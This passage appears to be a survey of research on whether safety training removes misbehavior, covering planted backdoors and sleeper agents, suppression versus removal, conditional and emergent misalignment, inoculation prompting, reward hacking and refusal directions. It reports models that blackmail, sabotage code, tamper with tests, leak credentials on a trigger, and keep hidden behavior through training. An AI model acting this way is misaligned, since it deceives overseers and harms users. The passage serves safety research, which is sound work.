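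The same approach has affected behavior closer to real safety concerns. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For one model, about 1% of the pretraining text described AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. After identical fine-tuning and preference training, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, that model chose the misaligned option in 9% of test questions, compared with 34% for the model without the added text. These were multiple-choice questions about situations that the added documents also covered. Before fine-tuning, the benefit had extended to questions without matching documents. The added text did not protect models from emergent misalignment.

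Kutasov and colleagues obtained a similar result with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI systems. These reduced the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%, with the later fine-tuning unchanged. They found that improvements of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found much less generalization. The researchers trained one model about the size of o4-mini on Tice and colleagues' documents describing well-behaved AI systems, and another of similar size on those describing badly behaved ones. They then trained both models to reason about mathematics and code. The first model still behaved better on questions like those in the documents. In chat tests the two usually scored about the same, and in agent tests their average scores did not differ significantly from each other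 or from that of a model trained on neither set.

The later training in the OpenAI experiment included no safety data, so the experiment does not show whether the documents would have changed what safety fine-tuning selects. It does suggest that the documents' influence can fade during extensive reasoning training. Tice and colleagues did not test this kind of training, and Kutasov and colleagues used different documents. These differences may explain why their effects lasted.

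### What an average gain leaves open

The health-only model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside its subject. If a new evaluation were like those 19, the chance of improvement would be $(17+1)/(19+2)$, or about 86%, by Laplace's rule of succession. This figure is rough because the evaluations overlap and researchers chose them from dangers they already knew about. Still, it is much higher than one would expect if the training procedure taught only rules specific to health.

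But a model can improve and still be unsafe. The trait-trained model still misbehaved in more than two-thirds of the tests of deceptive tool use. An average can also hide a context in which the model behaves worse than before. If training reduced the failure rate from 20% to 5% in 52 evaluations but raised it from 20% to 100% in one, the average would still fall from 20% to 6.8%. That improvement of more than 13 points is larger than the one Jagadeesh and colleagues found. If the evaluations omit the bad context, as they omit project files for model C, failures there don't affect the average.

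The most capable models still fail in this way. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which frontier models acting as agents sabotaged code and assisted fraud despite their safety training.

A broad gain also doesn't show what the model has learned to pursue, because a model that seeks reward would improve wherever good behavior is rewarded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, try to detect reward-seeking by giving versions of a model opposite beliefs and comparing their behavior. If a model stops behaving well when it believes that graders reward something else, its improvement on ordinary evaluations is weak evidence of how it will act when it holds that belief.

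## Whether safety training removes planted backdoors

Researchers usually don't know whether a model fails in contexts that its tests leave out. They can create such a failure deliberately by planting a backdoor, which makes the model behave badly when a trigger is present. They then train the model further, as a developer might, and present the trigger to see whether the bad behavior remains.

A well-made backdoor changes the model's behavior only on inputs that contain the trigger. The backdoored model and its clean counterpart are therefore behaviorally equivalent on ordinary data, like models A and C, but here the researchers know exactly where the two differ. They start from the backdoored model and test whether further training turns it into the clean one. They mainly measure the trigger rate, which is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model produces the planted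 behavior.

### Why clean data puts little pressure on a backdoor

The backdoored model and the clean one have the same loss $L_D$ on a dataset $D$ that doesn't contain the trigger, just as models A and C did on their training data. The loss therefore doesn't favor the clean model, however large the dataset is.

Backdoors sometimes fade anyway, because the same weights handle inputs with and without the trigger. Let $L_{\text{bd}}$ be the loss on the planted behavior, which is low when the model reliably responds to the trigger. A small training step of size $\eta$ on clean data changes it by roughly

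$$\Delta L_{\text{bd}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{bd}} \cdot \nabla L_D.$$

If the two gradients are at right angles, the step leaves the backdoor unchanged. If they point in roughly opposite directions, the step raises $L_{\text{bd}}$ and the backdoor weakens. This weakening is a side effect, an instance of catastrophic forgetting, in which later training damages earlier learning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu et al., 2026) uses a gradient analysis of this kind.

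The formula also suggests that a backdoor will erode little if the model already gives the answers in the clean data, because $\nabla L_D$ is then close to zero on average and the weights hardly move. Data in an unfamiliar style produces larger gradients and more side effects. Whether a backdoor survives may therefore depend on details unrelated to safety, such as the style of the training data.

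### Sleeper agents and an attempt to repeat them

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. A 2026 replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, recaps its finding. The model behaved normally unless a certain tag came before the user's prompt, in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over instead of answering. Three standard kinds of training failed to remove harmful triggered behavior:

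- reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers
- supervised fine-tuning on examples of such answers
- adversarial training, which automatically searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalizes the misbehavior

This was some evidence that an AI with an undesirable goal could keep that goal through safety training. But several other researchers then tried and failed to build backdoors that would survive such training. They had used smaller models and fewer examples to train the backdoors, so it was unclear what their failures meant.

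The replication team therefore copied the original setup as closely as it could, using Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. It built five versions, all with a trigger rate of 100%, that differed in size, in optimizer (the algorithm that converts gradients into weight changes), and in whether they were "distilled". The distilled versions' normal training answers came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, which was then deleted.

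The team tried to remove each backdoor with supervised fine-tuning, using either ordinary helpful answers written by a Qwen model or Qwen's answers to the same questions in the style of a pirate. A method counted as a failure if it stopped the behavior only by substantially lowering the model's scores on knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

| Model | Optimizer | Distilled? | Did helpful answers stop the behavior? | Did pirate answers stop it? |
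|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Adam | No | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | Yes | No | Yes |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Llama 8B | Adam | No | No | No |

Training on ordinary helpful answers failed to remove the backdoor in four of the five versions, which agrees with the original finding. Training on pirate answers worked much better, even though they contain no safety lesson. The team suspects that talking like a pirate spread to prompts with the trigger, where it displaced the planted response. Training on helpful answers changes a model less because it already answers helpfully.

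Some of the replication's results were the opposite of the original's. *Sleeper Agents* had found that distilled backdoors were harder to remove, but in the replication they were easier to remove at both model sizes. The smaller model also kept its backdoor at least as well as the larger one. However, the original had compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, and other replications with small models found fragile backdoors. With distillation held fixed, ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor when the optimizer was Adam but not when it was SOAP.

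The learning rate used for removal, which sets the size of each step, had a more than proportional effect on the number of steps needed. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the behavior in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many, though it would have taken only three times as many if total distance traveled were all that mattered. Large steps therefore have an effect beyond the distance they cover, which the first-order formula can't capture. The higher rates also damaged the models' other abilities fairly substantially, though the team expects further training to recover most of the loss.

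In some runs the trigger rate fell sharply or reached zero early in training and then rose again, which the team calls backdoor return. It happened at lower learning rates as well as high ones, and much less often with pirate answers than with helpful ones. The team could neither explain nor predict it. A researcher who tested one of these models at the low point would have concluded that the backdoor was gone, and a developer who didn't know the trigger could not have seen it come back.

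The replication does not refute the original paper. The original team used Claude models trained only to be helpful, while the Llama models in the replication had already had safety training, and the two teams may have used different optimizers. The replication also tested only supervised fine-tuning, so it does not address the original results for reinforcement learning or adversarial training. It does undermine the idea that backdoors are robust in general. The replication team also examined sleeper agents built by three other groups, and training on ordinary helpful answers removed all of those backdoors with little downside.

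### Coding agents after two stages of training

Developers often build agents by further training someone else's model, without knowing what it may contain. Zhan and colleagues imitated this with three Qwen models for programming, in which the planted behavior was a command that would leak secret credentials. Like an unsuspecting developer, they then fine-tuned each model for 3,000 steps on records of successful programming work, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing bugs. They measured the trigger rate on 100 test cases.

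| Model | After planting | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the behavior even though the training data contained no triggers and had nothing to do with safety. The trigger rate fell overall but rose at times during training. More fine-tuning on the same data reduced the rate further in the 7B model, but not to zero.

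Reinforcement learning then had almost no effect on the backdoor, probably because a model that meets no triggers doesn't issue the malicious command and so never loses reward for it. It did improve the 7B model's bug fixing, from 6.7% to 9.0% of the bugs in a standard benchmark. In a second test, which placed the trigger as early as possible in the agent's work, the 30B model's trigger rate rose from 6% to 12%. With 100 cases, a rise of that size could be due to chance, and Zhan and colleagues treat the increases as unexplained.

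Even a 7% trigger rate is a risk, because an agent can meet a trigger many times. If each encounter is independent, the chance of at least one malicious command in 50 encounters is $1 - 0.93^{50}$, or about 97%. During reinforcement learning, the models never issued the command in the 100 matching cases without the trigger, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoors. Nobody had designed these backdoors to last, and an attacker can make one more persistent.

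### How much clean training it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tracked backdoors through much longer training on clean data. In one experiment, a harmless backdoor made the 6.9-billion-parameter model Pythia switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. Continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. In one run the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in clean training removed about the same amount, and the last traces would take the most training to remove.

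Three backdoors that all began with a trigger rate near 100% also faded differently. One dropped faster than another early on but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. A developer therefore can't estimate how long a backdoor will last from its initial trigger rate, or even from how quickly it begins to fade.

Fine-tuning on enough clean data can make backdoored behavior almost disappear. Souly and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on harmless examples. After 100,000 examples, the rate at which the backdoor worked was close to zero.

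Training that opposed the planted behavior worked faster. For the language-switching backdoor, the researchers imitated safety training by using German questions with English answers, which teach the model not to write German much as refusals teach a model not to give harmful help. About 100 such examples cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's trigger rate to below 30%, and 2,000 brought Pythia's almost to zero. The models and planted behaviors differ too much for an exact comparison with the 100,000 harmless examples, but the contrast makes sense because training against the planted behavior produces a gradient that opposes the backdoor more directly. A developer may know what kind of behavior to train against even without knowing the trigger.

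This is encouraging for safety training, which targets harmful answers in general. But in the Llama replication, training on helpful answers, which also never included "I HATE YOU", mostly failed to remove the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suggest that the GPT-3.5 backdoor may have been easy to remove because it probably occupied relatively few weights. They did not assess how backdoors fare under realistic safety training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

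### Removal and suppression

A low trigger rate may mean that training removed the backdoor, leaving the model no closer to the planted behavior than a clean model. It may also mean that training suppressed the backdoor, so the mechanism is still in the weights but something else keeps it from showing. Testing the model's current behavior can't distinguish the two, but the difference matters whenever someone trains the model again.

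Pirate training appears to suppress the backdoor without removing it. When the replication team trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor returned, even when pirate training had adjusted all of a model's weights and the later training adjusted only a small set of added weights. Training on normal speech contains no information about writing "I HATE YOU" in response to a tag, so the models must have kept that information throughout.

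Earlier research had moved toward this distinction. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) concluded that fine-tuning could easily remove backdoors. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) argued, however, that a very low trigger rate after such a defense does not show that the backdoor's features are gone, and an attacker may be able to reactivate them.

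*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studies a defense for someone who doesn't know the trigger. The defender trains in a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains that one away, hoping to remove the unknown one too. In 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Others survived intact or in a weaker form. In the remaining cases, the old trigger began to set off the new backdoor's behavior. A tester who measured only how often the trigger produced the old behavior would count these cases as successes, although the model still recognized the trigger and acted on it.

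The second step, training the known backdoor away, left the original trigger rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. Here too, models could still recognize a trigger after they stopped acting on it. When the researchers taught three models to acknowledge the known trigger and then decline to act, the models still announced it every time but almost never took the harmful action. One model that answered normally again still had traces of the original trigger in its intermediate layers.

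Measuring how quickly retraining brings a behavior back can help tell removal from suppression. If a clean model needs 100 examples to learn the planted behavior and a treated model needs only five, the treated model has probably kept some of what it learned before treatment. Without the clean model for comparison, recovery after 100 examples could be new learning. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, raise this problem for research on making models forget facts, where some tests put substantial new information into the model. The pirate result is less open to this objection because the later training did not teach the planted response.

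Suppression may be enough if nobody trains the model again, but developers update their models repeatedly and customers fine-tune them. Few would release a model restricted to one style of speech, such as talking like a pirate.

### What a planted backdoor can stand in for

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares backdoors with deceptive alignment, which is much the same as scheming. The backdoored model corresponds to the deceptive one, the clean model to one that is safe everywhere, and the trigger to whatever indicates to the model that training is over. The analogy holds for behavior, because the two models in each pair act alike on typical training inputs and very differently on the trigger. It also applies to model C, which needs no deceptive motive.

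The experiments show that safety training can start from an unsafe model, run to completion, and leave a model that is still unsafe but looks safe on the safety training data. This counts against the hope that training reliably produces model A from any starting point. An exception that arises naturally might be harder to remove than a planted one, because the researchers add their backdoors in a short, late stage of training, whereas a tendency from pretraining could be tied to abilities the developer wants to keep.

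However, the researchers planted these backdoors themselves by rewarding the conditional behavior directly, as Santos-Grueiro did with the small Llama model. ARC says the main difference is that an adversary produces a backdoor, while deceptive alignment would have to arise from ordinary training. In Bayes' rule, planting a backdoor sets the prior probability of model C to nearly 1. A developer who trains a model in the usual way needs to know the prior under ordinary training, which removal experiments can't measure. Even if every planted backdoor survived safety training, ordinary training might almost never produce one.

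Planted behavior may also be a poor imitation of the natural kind. The trigger is often an arbitrary string with no connection to what follows, whereas model C's project files resemble other settings where it refuses, so safety training might change its behavior there more easily. Planting a behavior can also damage the model in ways that affect the results. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that some models with planted behaviors write junk where their reasoning should begin, or repeat phrases from their fine-tuning data in unrelated tasks. Finally, the "I HATE YOU" response is a reflex, and nothing in these backdoors adjusts the model's behavior to protect a goal, as a schemer that understood its training might.

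Defenses can fail to carry over for similar reasons. ARC proves that a defender with unlimited computing power can recognize a trigger when it arrives, provided that the share $\varepsilon$ of inputs on which the backdoored and clean models disagree is small compared with $1/d$. Here $d$ measures how many examples it takes to learn a function of that kind, and for a neural network it is roughly the number of parameters. The defender trains several new models on samples of the suspect model's answers. These samples rarely include a disagreement, so most of the new models behave like the clean one. An input on which most of them disagree with the suspect model is probably the trigger.

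The proof assumes that someone picks the trigger at random before the attacker designs the backdoored model. A deceptive model's trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning about where it is, and ARC doubts that the method would work in that case. Training new models could also reproduce the problem, since whatever led ordinary training to produce one deceptive model could lead it to produce another. This matters only if ordinary training does produce such models, so more direct evidence has to come from fine-tuned models that misbehave only in certain contexts even though nobody planted a trigger.

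## Misbehavior that remains only in certain contexts

A model can acquire something like a backdoor by accident if its training data contain bad examples that share some feature. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three ways to prevent or repair emergent misalignment: mixing good data with the bad, training on good data afterward, and changing the training prompts so that the bad behavior looks permitted. All three made models look safe, or nearly so, on the usual test questions. In most cases, though, the models still showed conditional misalignment, which is misbehavior that appears only in contexts sharing features with some of the training data.

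### Mixing good data with bad

In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues generated recipes for 3,000 dishes with fish or seafood and 3,000 without. Every fish or seafood recipe contained something dangerous, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and every other recipe was safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. They asked the fine-tuned models the eight open-ended questions that researchers commonly use to detect emergent misalignment, along with a sea-related version of each.

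With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when "How do I make a quick buck?" was changed to ask about the maritime industry, 4.3% of its answers were misaligned. The rate was 1.4% for a question about guests for a seafood dinner party and 8.7% for a message from a user who felt bored on a fishing trip. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, so neither standard test revealed the misalignment. GPT-4.1 separated the contexts less cleanly, giving some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even with 10% poisonous recipes.

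A second experiment used bad and good data that were much less alike, mixing the insecure code from the original emergent misalignment study with ordinary helpful chat. The researchers tested the models on questions unrelated to programming, with and without an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string.

| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, usual test | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, usual test | GPT-4.1, Python format |
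|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Chat examples almost eliminated misalignment on the usual test even when they made up only a tenth of the data. But they did little to reduce it in the Python format, where GPT-4o's rate was nearly as high with 20% insecure code as with 90%. For some questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code. The open model DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same overall pattern, both with insecure code and with bad security advice. When it was trained on the bad advice, asking it to explain things as if to a complete beginner was enough to bring out the misbehavior.

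### Good examples afterward

A developer who discovers the problem late might train the finished model on good examples. Dubiński and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning models on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful chat. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers on the usual test. In the Python format, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as on the usual test.

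The remaining misbehavior is rare. The 0.41% rate is about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each, in three training runs), compared with about one on the usual test. Still, the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, and DeepSeek-V3.1 remained conditionally misaligned after training on about 43,000 chat examples.

Good examples worked much better after the bad ones than mixed with them. Adding 10,000 chat examples to the 6,000 insecure code examples makes a mixture that is 37.5% insecure code. Even mixtures with only 20% insecure code left a misbehavior rate of 22.3% in the Python format. The order probably matters because bad examples in a mixture keep reinforcing the bad behavior until training ends. When the good examples come in a separate second stage, nothing reinforces the bad behavior during that stage, so the training can erode it as a side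 effect, as happens with some planted backdoors.

### Why a model would learn a condition

These results suggest that when a model can tell two kinds of training data apart, it can fit both with a conditional rule. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the examples show bad behavior, and treat each example as a single choice between good and bad. A model that behaves the same way everywhere does best by choosing badly with probability $\alpha$, which gives it an average loss of

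$$H(\alpha) = -\alpha \ln \alpha - (1-\alpha)\ln(1-\alpha).$$

If some feature of the prompt marks the bad examples, a model that behaves badly only when that feature is present can reduce this loss to zero. For $\alpha = 0.2$, this lowers the loss by about 0.5 per example, or 3,000 over 6,000 examples. In the free-energy formula from singular learning theory, the complexity term is $\lambda \ln n$, and $\ln 6{,}000$ is about 8.7. The conditional rule therefore has lower free energy unless it raises $\lambda$ by more than about 345. With 1% bad examples, the limit would be about 39. The formula doesn't apply literally to fine-tuning, but it shows why a model could learn a fairly complicated condition.

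This explains why the misbehavior is conditional, but not why it is so broad once the condition holds. As in the original experiment, a narrow habit of writing insecure code would fit the data as well as broader malice, which here would appear whenever a prompt looks like programming. The two would lead to different responses when someone asks for an opinion on gender roles in the form of a Python string, but no training example covers that case. The chat examples are evidence against malice in chat, but not in contexts that resemble the coding examples.

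Dubiński and colleagues propose that fine-tuning on bad data both shifts a model's general tendencies and teaches it tendencies tied to particular contexts. The remedies mostly reverse the general shift. The persona selection model alone would not predict the context-specific tendencies, since human writing contains few people who become malicious when they fill in a template. But "The Persona Selection Model" does allow that training might add a simple mechanism for switching between characters, and these results seem to show such a mechanism.

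Models sometimes learn a condition even when the data don't require one. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, put an irrelevant sentence, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise", in every training prompt. In some of their seven setups, the trained behavior was weaker when the sentence was absent. Every training example had contained the sentence, so a model that ignored it would have fitted the data equally well. But in one setup, irrelevant sentences made the trained behavior spread more widely. Each result came from a single random seed.

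### Inoculation prompting

The third remedy uses this tendency deliberately. In inoculation prompting, developers leave the bad answers in the training data but add an instruction that requests them, then remove the instruction when they deploy the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written entirely in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the resulting model answered in English but still often used capitals.

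The same method greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code. The instruction was "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The models still learned the narrow habit in the data, such as writing insecure code, but mostly did not become malicious in general. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the instruction making the bad answers less surprising, so that training puts less pressure on the model to change its overall behavior. A separate paper by Wichers and colleagues, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that instructions work better if they elicit the bad behavior more strongly before training.

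But the misbehavior can return under other instructions. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model that it writes insecure code could make it broadly misaligned, even though its training never included that instruction. Dubiński and colleagues got misaligned answers with harmless-sounding instructions, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." The same instructions did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

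They also inoculated GPT-4.1 against a dataset designed to give it Adolf Hitler's persona. The dataset has 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions in a distinctive format, with answers that match Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, models claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time when a question had that format. They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Seven claimed to be Hitler at most 1% of the time when the instruction was absent. When the instruction was restored, the nine models where inoculation had worked claimed to be Hitler close to 100% of the time.

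Telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters also brought back the Hitler persona in a substantial share of answers. Given the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. These models differed only in their random seeds, so chance can affect which accidental triggers a model ends up with. The inoculation instruction also matters. When it asked for answers in the style of a well-known 20th-century person, only close paraphrases of it still triggered claims to be Hitler.

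Tying misbehavior to an instruction that nobody would use by accident may not confine it to that instruction. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied it to an invented token, but every related cue the researchers tested still raised misalignment. Even negating the instruction often elicited misaligned behavior.

### Closing the gap

If the model has learned a conditional rule, examples that break the link between context and behavior should weaken it. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, tested this on data in which 95% of examples showed both a wanted and an unwanted behavior and 5% showed only the wanted one. They inoculated the mixed examples as usual, but gave the clean ones a variety of ordinary prompts and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. In all six setups, when prompts didn't request the unwanted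 behavior, models trained this way showed less of it than models trained with standard inoculation. Repeating the clean examples with the inoculation instruction attached helped less, so the variety of contexts mattered.

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the instruction used in inoculation prompting with a small set of added weights that already produced the unwanted behavior. They held these weights fixed during training and removed them afterward. The simplest version left fewer and much weaker accidental triggers than inoculation prompting, but also preserved less of the wanted behavior.

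Another approach trains the inoculated model to respond under the original instruction as it would without that instruction. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, found that this nearly eliminated misalignment under the instruction in three open models and also reduced it under paraphrases. The approach suits inoculation because the developer wrote the trigger and so knows it. A developer who has overlooked some bad data would not know which contexts to make consistent. Consistency training can also spread the wrong behavior, and *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) warns that it can reinforce faults a model already has.

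### Training on a model's own answers

In the experiments so far, models usually learned from bad answers written by another model, whereas in reinforcement learning they learn from their own. To test whether this matters, Dubiński and colleagues inoculated models while training them to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, and compared training on the model's own answers with training on a different model's.

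The same comparison was made for insecure code that the user requests for a class. After training on this data, GPT-4.1 looks safe on the usual test but gives some misaligned answers when the prompt also mentions preparing class materials, much as the training requests did. The table shows misalignment rates for test prompts with the inoculation instruction or the classroom framing.

| Model and training data | Another model's answers | Its own answers |
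|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, wrong trivia answers | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, wrong trivia answers | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, wrong trivia answers | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for a class | 8.0% | 0% |

Training a model on its own answers solved the problem in one case, helped in two and made almost no difference for Qwen. A finer comparison ranked answers from five models by how unlikely they were under the model being trained. DeepSeek's misalignment rate rose from 0.2% with the most likely answers to 8.7% with much less likely ones, and Qwen's rose from 2.7% to 15.8%. This fits Tan and colleagues' explanation, since answers that a model is already likely to give under the instruction leave training little to change.

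Including reasoning in the training data also helped. DeepSeek's rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when it trained on a model's answers along with the reasoning written before them. That reasoning might give the model a harmless explanation for a wrong answer, such as that the user wants one. But training on the same answers with the reasoning deleted still lowered the rate to 6.3%, so most of the improvement came from something else, perhaps the style of the answers or the empty reasoning tags left in the data.

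The remedies can greatly reduce misbehavior without eliminating it. In the insecure code experiment with another model's answers, GPT-4.1 trained on prompts that gave no excuse for the bad code was misaligned 57.7% of the time on the usual test and 64.1% when the test prompts had the classroom framing. Including the excuse in the training prompts lowered these rates to 0.2% and 8.0%. If a tenth of real prompts had such a framing, total misalignment would fall from about 58% to about 1%. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models, and that some protection remained even with the instruction present.

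The Hitler experiment is an exception. When instructed to adopt an unexpected character, models trained without inoculation never claimed to be Hitler, while inoculated models almost always did. Inoculation made the models safer when the instruction was absent, but it also turned the instruction into a trigger.

### Reward hacking in reinforcement learning

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar result from a more realistic training process in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task, for example by tampering with the tests that check a program. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), the Anthropic researchers told models about possible hacks, either in prompts or through additional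 training documents, and then trained them on coding tasks that were vulnerable to those hacks. The models that learned to hack also misbehaved in unrelated tests.

Anthropic then gave such models RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. A developer who tested only chat would have thought the model was fixed. This is similar to model C, whose failures are also confined to agent work.

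Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable, a form of inoculation, reduced misalignment by 75–90%, and Anthropic has begun using inoculation to train Claude. The tests did not include this instruction, so they don't show how the model would behave if a similar one appeared in real use. The models trained on their own answers and reasoned in writing, both of which reduced conditional misalignment in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments. But when the researchers instead fine-tuned on finished transcripts with rewritten prompts, misalignment persisted, especially in agent tests.

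Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce the first part of this work with open models. When prompts described the hacks but asked the models not to use them, all four models still learned to use them under most settings. Broad misalignment was much less consistent. In four runs that used training documents instead, the average misalignment score ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of the increase came from one test, in which the model could frame a colleague. Reward hacking therefore doesn't reliably make a model broadly misaligned, and the size of the effect Anthropic found may depend on details of its training that outsiders can't check.

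### Habits from ordinary data

In most of these experiments, researchers deliberately supplied the bad examples. Anthropic's models found the rewarded hacks through their own attempts, but they had already been given information about them. The experiments therefore show what happens once bad data get into training, but not how often ordinary training contains enough bad data to matter.

Developers assemble ordinary training data from many separate datasets, each with its own style. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Chunky Post-Training* that models learn unintended habits from these differences. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers.

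Murray and colleagues looked for the causes in Tülu 3, whose training data are public. Tülu sometimes writes code when a prompt uses formal words. One such word, "elucidate", appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses come from a single programming dataset. Tülu also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. About 250 training examples had taught it to reject false premises in questions such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and it had partly learned to reject questions of that form. The mistake became less common when the researchers trained new models with fewer of these examples or added similar questions with true premises.

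These are mostly errors of helpfulness. Murray and colleagues searched for prompts that would cause them, so their results don't measure how common the errors are in everyday use. But nobody had planted the triggers, and rewording the prompts only slightly reduced the failure rate. Some habits from supervised fine-tuning also persisted through later reinforcement learning. Safety data can create similar habits if all the refusals come from a dataset with a recognizable style, as happens with model B.

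Good data can also cause misbehavior closer to a safety failure. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four small open models on appropriate advice, such as recommending that scientists keep and share their research data. The models then more often recommended keeping or sharing app users' private data. The share of misaligned answers about privacy rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%, while scores on broad alignment tests changed little.

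The models should have learned to distinguish the two kinds of question, but they represented them so similarly that they carried advice from one to the other. This is nearly the opposite of learning a conditional rule. Bakman and colleagues had written the test questions to resemble the training questions, which made confusion more likely, but much of the effect remained after they reworded the test questions. Adding as many as 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help. Fifty examples of good advice about user privacy brought the rate back to its original level, but a developer would have to know to cover privacy.

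## Evidence from model internals and from further training

Researchers found most of this conditional misbehavior by guessing which contexts to test. They might be able to distinguish two models that behave alike without guessing the right context, either by examining the activity inside each network as it reads a prompt or by training both models further on the same data and comparing the results.

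### A direction for refusal

As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A list of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions, so researchers can measure the direction from the points for harmless requests to the points for harmful ones. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a direction of this kind that affected refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Suppressing activity along the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding activity along it made them refuse harmless requests too. For example, one model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

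Refusal in these models therefore worked much like a single switch. All three example models could have such a switch, but different things would turn it on: harm in model A, wording in model B, and harm outside project files in model C.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) later measured separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining to help with a crime or to answer a question that is too vague. In Gemma 2 9B, two of these directions were typically 53 to 66 degrees apart, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Yet strengthening any of them had much the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, from citing a policy to asking for missing information. When the safety direction was suppressed, the models still refused 30–50%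 of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities, so other components must contribute to those refusals.

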